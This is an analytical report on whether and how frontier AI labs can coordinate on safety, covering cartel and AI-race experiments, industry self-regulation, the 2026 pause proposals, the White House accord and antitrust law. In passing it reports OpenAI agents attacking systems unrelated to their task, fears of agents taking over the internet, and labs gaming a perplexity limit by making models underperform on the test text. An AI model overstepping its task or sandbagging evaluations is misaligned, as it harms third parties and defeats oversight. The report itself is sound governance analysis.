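Labs could also easily reach and faithfully keep an agreement that harms everyone else, as members of a price cartel do. *ai centralization and the one ring* warns that a few projects could collude and gain much the same power as a single one. Suppose three labs agree to withhold their best hacking tools. The agreement might protect hospitals from attack, or it might deny hospitals' own security teams the tools they need and keep new companies out of the market. Outsiders could better judge such an agreement if the labs published its terms and let any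 newcomer that met the same safety standard compete.

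## Experiments and field studies on rivals, cooperation and safety

In market experiments, two firms sometimes keep prices high without communicating, but four or more almost never do. Larger groups can keep prices high once they are able to talk. Agreements among dozens of real companies have held where members inspected one another and breaches were penalized. The number of frontier labs may therefore matter less than how well they can detect and punish breaches of an agreement.

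### Agreeing on prices in the laboratory

In these experiments, volunteers act as firms. Each round they choose a price or an amount to produce, and the experimenters pay them according to their profits. Firms collude when they jointly hold prices above the competitive level, and the collusion is tacit if they do it without communicating.

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Two are few and four are many*, compared markets of two to five firms. Pairs sometimes colluded, but groups of four or more did not. Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018), in *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, combined earlier experiments with two of their own and found that tacit collusion fell when the number of firms rose from two to three, and again from three to four. More practice doesn't seem to help larger groups collude. When Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran markets for 1,200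 rounds, pairs slowly became collusive, but no four-firm market did so permanently.

Simple arithmetic explains part of this. Suppose customers all buy from the cheapest firm, and a price war follows any undercutting. A firm that colludes earns 1/n of the monopoly profit every round, where n is the number of firms. A firm that undercuts the others earns nearly the whole monopoly profit once and then nothing. If δ is the chance of another round, collusion pays when:

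δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

To sustain collusion, two firms need at least a 50 percent chance of another round, four need 75 percent and eight need 87.5 percent. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* found that, with the incentive to collude held constant, the number of firms had no direct effect on collusion. A larger group of labs might therefore keep an agreement as reliably as two labs would, provided each lab gained as much from keeping it.

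Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, tested what happens when firms can talk. They put 168 students into markets where the monopoly price was 100 and production cost nothing. In most markets, the students first played without communicating and then could exchange typed messages for a minute before each round, but nobody could enforce a promise.

| Firms | Average price without talking | Average price with talking | Difference |
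|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 43 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 75 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 63 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 54 |

Talking raised prices in every market, and it helped groups of four the most because pairs already did fairly well without it. Eight firms did better than theory allows. After the first 20 rounds, the chance of another round was 5/6, which is too low in theory for eight firms to sustain collusion.

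The effect also lasted after the students could no longer talk. In four-firm markets where they could talk only at first, the average price afterwards was 67, compared with 6 in four-firm markets where students had not yet talked. There were only six markets of each kind, so the exact difference is uncertain.

In a second experiment, described in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018) had 180 people choose quantities instead of prices. Once they could talk, groups of two, four and six firms all produced close to the amount that maximised their joint profit, and the number of firms made no significant difference.

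The two experiments probably had different results because cheating harms the other firms more in the price game. A single firm that undercuts the others takes every sale, whereas a firm that overproduces in the quantity game only lowers the price somewhat for everyone. By the same logic, many labs could keep a common rule if one lab's breach did the others little harm, but they would find it much harder if a short head start could win most of the market.

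### Why safety is harder to agree on than prices

Firms profit from agreeing on prices. In Fonseca and Normann's four-firm markets, joint profits were more than 13 times as high when the firms talked to each other. A safety agreement, however, usually costs its members money, and much of the benefit goes to other people.

Suppose four labs could each spend $1 billion on extra tests, and together the tests would prevent $10 billion of expected harm. If $1.2 billion of that harm would fall on the labs, split equally, each would pay $1 billion to avoid a $0.3 billion loss. Talking would not persuade them to test, although the public would gain. If $6 billion would fall on the labs, each would avoid a $1.5 billion loss under a rule that made all four test. A lab that tested alone would avoid only about $0.4 billion, so it would still need the others to agree. The price experiments are informative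 about this second case, in which members gain by acting together but lose by acting alone.

An agreement to slow development might raise labs' profits until an outsider caught up, because a lab that develops more slowly can spend less on research, its largest cost. That would make such an agreement easier to reach than one on testing, but also easier to abuse.

The laboratory firms had another advantage over labs, because their screens showed everyone's price after each round. Labs can't see one another's unreleased models.

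### People in a simulated AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of online volunteers play competing technology companies. Of the 471 people they recruited, 340 finished and 338 entered the main analysis. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps.

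In each round, players earned 2p each if both chose Safe and 4p each if both chose Unsafe. If one chose Safe and the other Unsafe, the Unsafe player earned 4.8p and the Safe player 1.2p. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won £2, or £1 in a tie, but might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the player's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

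The expected earnings per player in a typical nine-round game show what each group faced:

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe round against a rival who is always Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £1.18 | £1.22 | £2.18 |
| 60% | £1.18 | £0.54 | £2.06 |
| 90% | £1.18 | £0.14 | £1.99 |

At a maximum risk of 60 or 90 percent, both players did much better if both held back. But a single Unsafe round was enough to win the race, and almost as tempting at 90 percent as at 60. This may be why the main planned comparison found no difference between the two groups. From the second round on, players in both groups chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. Players' general willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices either.

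Players chose Unsafe more often, 64 percent of the time, when the maximum risk was 10 percent. This is weak evidence of recklessness because a pair earned slightly more at that risk level by racing than by holding back. Fernández Domingos and Han also added this group later, and it had a much larger share of South African participants than the group with a 60 percent maximum risk.

The rival's previous move was the best predictor of whether a player chose Unsafe. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after the rival had done so, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent.

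The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, equivalent to a rise in probability from 50 to 57 percent. This result is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance when the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimated effect of being further behind was in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned either analysis in advance.

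The risk in the game is very unlike the dangers in most formal models of an AI race, because only a winner could suffer a setback and a careless player never harmed the rival or anyone else. Everyone played in pairs, so the experiment provides no evidence on whether more rivals would have made players less careful.

#### What small stakes can show

Experiments with a few pounds at stake are most useful for testing causes. Fonseca and Normann set the number of firms in each market, so earlier collusion could not have affected that number, as it can in real industries. Small-stakes experiments can also show whether people match a rival's risky move at all.

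They are a poor guide to how often a company's board would do so when billions of dollars and its licence to operate are at risk. Professional experience may matter less than one would expect. Fonseca and colleagues cite an experiment by Waichman, Requate and Siang in which managers and students behaved alike when they could talk freely.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the two-player game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, Unsafe made up 17 percent of GPT-5-nano's choices, 22 percent of Claude Sonnet 5's, 33 percent of Claude Opus 5's and 54 percent of GPT-5.4-nano's. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent, and people averaged 56 percent. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe nearly every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent, the choices that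 would earn a pair the most.

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using two of the models:

| Players | GPT-5-nano, share of Unsafe choices | GPT-5.4-nano, share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 22% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily more or less cautious as the group grew. The races can't isolate the effect of more rivals, because the payoffs also changed with group size. If everyone chose Safe, each player earned 0.33 points a round in a group of three, earned nothing in a group of four and lost 0.2 points in a group of five.

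Instructions had a far larger effect than group size. Telling a model that its company's executive was very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised its share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If labs ever let AI agents make development decisions, the agents' instructions could matter more than the number of competitors they face.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model that was not one of the seven. It correctly recalled the rules 97 percent of the time but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time.

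### How long real cartels last

Real cartels provide evidence with much higher stakes. In *What Determines Cartel Success?*, Levenstein and Suslow (2006) reviewed a wide range of studies and found that cartels lasted about five years on average, though many collapsed within a year and some lasted for decades. Cheating occasionally ended a cartel, but more often new competitors entered or members disagreed over how to adjust the agreement when conditions changed.

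The number of cartel members mattered, though less than in laboratory markets where participants cannot talk. Concentration made collusion easier, but many cartels succeeded in industries with many firms. Those cartels almost always relied on an industry association. Successful cartels also spent heavily on monitoring, for example by having members report their sales to one another or to an outside auditor.

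Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, studied 81 international cartels convicted in the United States or Europe since 1990. A third had a scheme for compensating members when sales differed from the agreed shares, and those cartels were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up, perhaps because members retaliated mainly when the agreement was already failing. A member close to bankruptcy also made collusion harder to maintain, because it needed money too soon to wait for the rewards of colluding. All 81 cartels had been caught, so those that escaped detection may have worked differently.

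The finding about new competitors is the most worrying for frontier labs. A pacing agreement among the leaders would have to cover followers who are only months behind, or the followers could overtake them during a long pause. A lab that depended on its next round of funding might also behave like the cartel member close to bankruptcy. But labs could borrow the idea of compensation. If a lab delayed a model for safety reasons, rivals that gained customers from the delay could pay it, although antitrust authorities might object.

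### Banks, competition and caution

Banking is a closer parallel for the risk, because a bank's failure can harm people who had no part in its decisions. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) argued that competition had made American banks less careful by reducing the future profits they would lose if they failed.

Competition can encourage banks to take risks by reducing the future profits they would lose if they failed. Suppose a gamble is equally likely to earn a bank $100 million or make it fail, with the government repaying depositors. The bank refuses if its future profits are worth $150 million but accepts if new competitors reduce them to $50 million. Keeley tested this idea on large American banks in the 1970s and 1980s, when states were removing limits on competition. Banks that investors valued more highly relative to their assets held more capital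 and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, a sign that depositors considered them safer.

Boyd and De Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, pointed out that concentration can have the opposite effect by changing what borrowers do. Suppose a business can use a loan for a safe project that returns 10 percent or a risky one that returns 16 percent half the time and otherwise loses all the money, leaving the bank with the loss. At 3 percent interest, the owner earns 7 percent from the safe project and an average of 6.5 percent from the risky one. If a bank with few competitors charges 8 percent, the safe project earns the owner 2 percent and the risky one an average of 4 percent, so the owner chooses the risky project and the bank has more bad loans.

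Boyd, De Nicoló and Jalal later found that banks in more concentrated markets were closer to failure, both among about 2,500 small rural American banks and in a sample covering 134 countries. Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010) showed how both theories could be right. More competition reduces defaults, but it also reduces the profit on good loans that covers losses on bad ones. In their model, the risk of bank failure typically falls as the first few banks enter a market and rises as more follow.

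Boyd and De Nicoló's argument depends on borrowers, who have no obvious counterpart in AI. Keeley's applies more directly to frontier AI, because a lab worth a trillion dollars has a great deal to lose from a disaster. But even such a lab can't lose more than it is worth, so it has little financial reason to prevent harm beyond that amount.

### Garages that test emissions

Competition can also make safety checks less strict. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State, which restricted what garages could charge and so limited price competition. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates, and drivers whose cars failed were more likely to go elsewhere next time. The study did not assign competitors at random, but the loss of customers gives garages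 a clear motive to be lenient.

The parallel applies to the firms that audit labs rather than the labs themselves. If a lab can choose and pay its own auditor, a strict auditor may lose the contract to a more lenient one, and having more auditors could make this worse.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a way to make pollution audits more honest in Gujarat, India. They randomly selected some factories to receive an assigned auditor, who was paid a fixed fee from a central fund and whose readings were sometimes rechecked. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't, and the factories then polluted less. A regulator could use the same arrangement for AI audits, regardless of the number of labs.

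### Nuclear power and chemicals

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. All of the roughly fifty companies that ran reactors joined. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) explains that they cooperated because another serious accident at any plant could have closed the whole industry.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sent teams that included engineers from other companies to inspect and grade each plant. Chief executives learned one another's grades at private meetings, and the industry's own insurer charged badly run plants more. INPO could also rely on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, which could close a plant. When the commission shut the Peach Bottom plant in 1987 after finding operators asleep, INPO pressed the owner's board to replace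 its senior managers.

Unplanned automatic shutdowns per reactor fell from about seven in 1980 to fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. Nobody can say how much of this drop the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations caused, because every operator belonged to it and the government tightened its own rules over the same years.

The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, had a similar origin but much weaker enforcement. American manufacturers adopted it in the late 1980s, after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes of good practice, but in the early years no outsider checked whether they did, and the association expelled no one for failing to. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared about 3,600 plants between 1987 and 1996 and found that members' plants improved their environmental record no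 faster than other plants, and possibly more slowly.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger later found that the programme's effect depended on the kind of harm. Members' plants released about 16 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than similar plants outside the programme, but the programme reduced accidents by more than two-thirds. One explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms its neighbours. If labs behave the same way, they will keep promises to protect their models from theft more faithfully than promises to prevent harm to strangers.

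Frontier labs resemble nuclear companies in that a disaster at one could bring restrictions on all of them. But in INPO's early years most nuclear companies were regional monopolies, so a cautious company didn't lose customers to a reckless one. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety did not deteriorate, and improved on some measures, at reactors whose owners began selling power in competitive markets around 2000. A reactor earns nothing while it is shut down for safety reasons, so safety and profit went together. A lab, by contrast, can keep selling a model that carries a small risk of catastrophe, and it loses revenue if it stops.

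## How frontier labs have tried to coordinate, and what antitrust law allows

Since 2023, frontier labs have agreed to share safety information, publish safety policies and hire auditors, but they have not agreed to limit how fast they develop models. Some of these steps were quick to take because there are only a few leading labs, but even this small group has not settled what a limit should measure or how to include developers abroad. An agreement on such a limit could also be illegal under American antitrust law.

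### Early commitments

In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that the forum runs a fund for independent safety research and has had an information-sharing agreement since March 2025. Very few details of how the sharing works are public, so outsiders can't judge how well members keep to the agreement. The forum's small membership probably made the agreement easier to reach, since a company will more readily describe its security weaknesses to five known rivals than to fifty.

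Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Samsung and the Chinese lab Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to set a threshold for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that threshold. About a dozen companies had published policies by the following spring. The large number of signatories didn't prevent agreement, because each company set its own threshold and no outside body checked whether the company had crossed it.

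A pause was much harder to arrange. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking every lab to stop its largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no lab paused. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that no lab could be confident that the others would pause too.

OpenAI and Anthropic went further on testing in 2025 by evaluating each other's models, but they focused on models they had already released. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests they did so because sharing unreleased models might have drawn regulators' attention.

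By mid-2026, Anthropic had said publicly that it expected to slow down or pause if other labs at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It wanted labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions. It also wanted agreement beforehand on what would start a pause, what would end it and who would decide.

### The call to pace the frontier

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown without waiting for the others (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). His reasons were that AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

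Amodei did not propose to stop training models. The aim was to gain perhaps a year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and to use that time to study and correct their behaviour. The plan has three steps:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
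3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match that commitment, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon added their support. Fudenberg and Koh also mention an open letter in which more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing.

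The first step has largely happened. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six METR staff had received employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named four outside organisations that would work inside the company. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the organisations to delay publication.

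Because there are so few labs, a handful of executives could respond on behalf of most of the American frontier within days. But the first step didn't need an agreement, because a lab can admit evaluators and still develop as fast as it likes. The second step would slow labs down, and they have not taken it. Amodei wrote that some of the most useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would require government support.

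### The White House accord

The government responded on 29 September, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The accord is one page long and calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

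Companies promise internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended. They also promise to give oversight staff enough power to keep models from hacking into other systems. Independent auditors are to assess the models, and an independent committee of each company's board is to review reports on the controls.

The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding," and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. It also doesn't limit how fast labs develop AI, so Gan's model predicts that it won't slow the race. Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta both called it a start. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI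 safety but didn't say who might sit on it.

The first deadlines followed in December. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose auditors a month before they know which standards to have them apply. If each company also pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient, as did the New York garages that tested car emissions.

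The leaders of six companies could meet over lunch, which would have been much harder with thirty. The accord still needed a president to host it, and it requires little that would make a signatory lose customers. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" could reduce the risk.

### A limit based on perplexity

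On 30 November, OpenAI made the first proposal for a measurable limit. Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that labs agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise that limit in stages. A lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman also said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

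OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the yardstick. To calculate it, a lab gives a model some text and records the probability that the model assigned to each token before seeing it. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities. If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 (the cube root of their product, 1/64), so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A limit would require perplexity to stay above a set value until the safeguards were ready.

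Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but made three objections:

- Perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable.
- Labs could easily game it.
- A limit would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text.

A lab might game the measure by changing how its model divides text into tokens. Suppose a model divides a document into 130 tokens and has a perplexity of 5. If it divided the same document into 100 longer tokens and predicted the whole document equally well, its perplexity would be about 8 (5^1.3), so it would look weaker than it is. Labs could prevent this by measuring per character instead of per token, but it would be harder to stop a lab from training a model to do badly on the test text.

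The exchange took four days and involved figures that labs usually keep private. It would be hard to get thirty labs to respond that quickly. But any single measure will restrict some labs sooner than others, depending on how they train their models, so even two labs can have opposing interests in which measure is chosen. A common rule probably needs several measures and outside testers who can change the tests without warning.

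### Companies outside the agreements

All six signatories of the White House accord are American. No Chinese lab signed it, and neither did Mistral or Amazon. The Seoul commitments, which required less, had wider membership.

These absences matter more for a speed limit than for audits. If six labs hire auditors, their models may become safer whatever other labs do. If the six slow down, close followers such as the developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro could overtake them, much as new competitors ended many price cartels. The accord therefore doesn't meet Anthropic's condition for a pause, that well-resourced labs in several countries should stop together.

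In early August, the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to settle a voluntary framework for frontier models. Smaller American labs were unhappy that the government kept the text private, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). A small group can negotiate faster in private, but companies left out of the talks can't follow rules they haven't seen, or check whether those rules put them at a disadvantage.

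### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Hua and Belfield pointed out the conflict between cooperation on AI and competition law in *AI & Antitrust* (2021), long before the labs proposed to pace development. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts apply it in two ways.

Some agreements are illegal per se, meaning that a court condemns them without asking why the companies made them. Examples include price fixing, which is the best known, and output restrictions, in which competitors agree to produce or develop less. A coordinated pause has the same form as an output restriction, because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products.

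Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. The plaintiff must first show harm, usually by proving that the companies have market power. The companies must then show a benefit, and the plaintiff can answer that they could have achieved it in a less restrictive way.

The Supreme Court doesn't treat every output restriction as illegal per se. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), colleges had agreed to limit how many football games appeared on television. The Court said such limits are ordinarily illegal per se. It applied the rule of reason because a sports league can't exist without some common rules, but it still found that the limits violated antitrust law.

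Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided competition was good for the public, so an industry could not exempt itself by arguing that competition in its field was too dangerous.

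Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic in the case of frontier AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and most of it would fall on people who never bought anything from the labs. But a lab's lawyers would have to consider that a successful plaintiff receives treble damages, so if an illegal pause cost customers $1 billion, the labs would owe $3 billion. State attorneys general can also sue, even if the federal government approves of the pause.

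Informal support from the White House would not be a reliable defence either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and encouraged their plan to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court ruled that such approval gave them no immunity, because only Congress could grant an exemption.

#### The first lawsuit

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the owner of xAI, in September 2026, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports the claim that a slowdown could harm paying subscribers. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver,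 and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one.

The consumers will have to prove an agreement, because competitors may legally make the same decision independently. Read together, the two statements could look like an offer and an acceptance. But OpenAI's most concrete promise was to match Anthropic on outside evaluators, which doesn't reduce what either company sells. Even if the case fails, it gives executives a reason to make fewer of the public statements through which the labs had begun to coordinate.

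### How the design of a pause changes the risk

The most detailed proposal for a pause comes from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Labs would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and notify the other labs, which would stop work on similar models. Everyone would resume once the models met agreed safety thresholds. Felstead's assessment of the legal risk depends on how firmly the labs commit themselves:

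| Version | Risk under Section 1 | Main practical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement | Rivals can keep going |
| Each lab signs a contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers pauses | Moderate, because one lab's failed test still restricts the others | A lab can refuse to sign |
| The labs sign an agreement with one another | High, and possibly illegal per se | Its terms could be used against the labs in court |
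| A law requires labs to pause | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy | Congress has to pass it |

An effective pause would be legally dangerous for labs. It would require firm commitments, a duty to notify one another, inspections and consequences for cheating, and a plaintiff could use any of these to prove that an agreement existed.

In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Felstead thinks that a promise to stop competing might count as OpenAI's own decision. But a competitor would presumably have to accept the assistance, and that could be enough to turn the promise into an agreement to restrict output, which may violate antitrust law.

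By the same reasoning, the White House accord carries little antitrust risk, because each company promises to control and audit its own models without promising to produce less. An agreement to limit perplexity would be much riskier, because it would commit competitors to hold back better products.

### Protection for joint research and standards

Labs can cooperate on much safety work without pausing. Miller, who practises at the law firm V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they have more room for this than the debate over a waiver suggests, because several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

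The National Cooperative Research and Production Act covers joint ventures for research and testing. Courts must judge them by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government of a venture can limit any damages to the actual loss. In the earlier example, the labs would owe $1 billion instead of $3 billion. The act excludes agreements to restrict output, however, so it would protect a joint test of dangerous capabilities but not a joint decision to delay the models that failed.

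In 2004, Congress extended similar protection to organisations that develop technical standards, but not to the companies that take part. Those companies can still be liable if they misuse the process, as in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). Makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, had recruited people to attend a standards meeting and vote against plastic conduit. If frontier labs wrote a safety standard that open-weight models couldn't meet, they would need technical reasons for it and a process in which those models' developers had a fair say.

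Felstead proposes four changes, none of which would exempt labs from antitrust law in general:

- Congress could amend the research act to allow output restrictions in response to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability. The process would have to be public, limited in time and open to review.
- Congress could create an exemption for sharing information about AI risks, modelled on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which allows competitors to exchange data on cyber threats.
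- The Department of Justice and the FTC could issue guidelines saying that they will judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason.
- The Department of Justice could encourage labs to request a business review, in which it gives its view of a specific plan before the companies carry it out.

The agencies may be willing to issue guidelines. They withdrew their old ones on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026. Guidelines wouldn't bind the states. The attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia sent their own comments, according to the law firm Wiley's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations* (2026). An American exemption wouldn't protect the labs in Europe, and Constantin points out that they have nobody there to ask for a waiver.

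#### Opposition to an exemption

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging". This is a version of the charge that safety rules protect incumbents. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption.

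Ferguson's objection is weaker than it looks, because a company that wanted a legal limit on development could reasonably ask for permission to coordinate until Congress passed one. But a broad exemption would be a mistake even if the companies are sincere, because a joint slowdown could raise the labs' profits and the exemption could also cover talks that moved from safety to prices. Felstead's amendment would avoid most of this problem by requiring a specific danger, an end date and outside review.

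### Why fewer labs attract more suspicion

Antitrust agencies are more suspicious of cooperation in concentrated markets, where a common rule should be easiest to negotiate. Their old guidelines had a safe harbour for collaborations whose members together held no more than 20 percent of the market. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) has asked the agencies to restore it and to add a second safe harbour for joint research, with a 25 percent limit.

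Leading labs are too large for either safe harbour. Even if the market is defined to include all generative AI sales, which were about $50 billion in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had about 34 percent and OpenAI about 20 percent, for a combined share of about 54 percent. In a market of thirty equal labs, by contrast, seven could run a joint research programme within the 25 percent limit.

The old guidelines also had a safe harbour for joint research if at least three comparable research efforts remained outside the joint project. If only the five leading American labs count, a project could include at most two of them and still qualify. Neither safe harbour applied to agreements that were illegal per se.

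These limits on market share matter more for joint research than for a common rule. A rule that binds every lab covers the whole market, however many labs there are, so it could never fall within the limits. If a court treated the rule as an output restriction, the labs' market shares wouldn't matter. Concentration makes the legal problem worse mainly under the rule of reason, because a plaintiff can more easily prove market power in a concentrated market.

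A single dominant lab wouldn't have this problem, because Section 1 applies only to agreements between separate companies. Antitrust law therefore hinders a private pause most when there are a few strong labs, which is also the most likely outcome for frontier AI.

A federal law requiring every American lab to pause at the same thresholds would avoid the conflict with antitrust law, and would also bind companies that refused to join a voluntary agreement. Such a law is not close to passing, because Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress is deadlocked. It would also leave out the Chinese developers who are only months behind.
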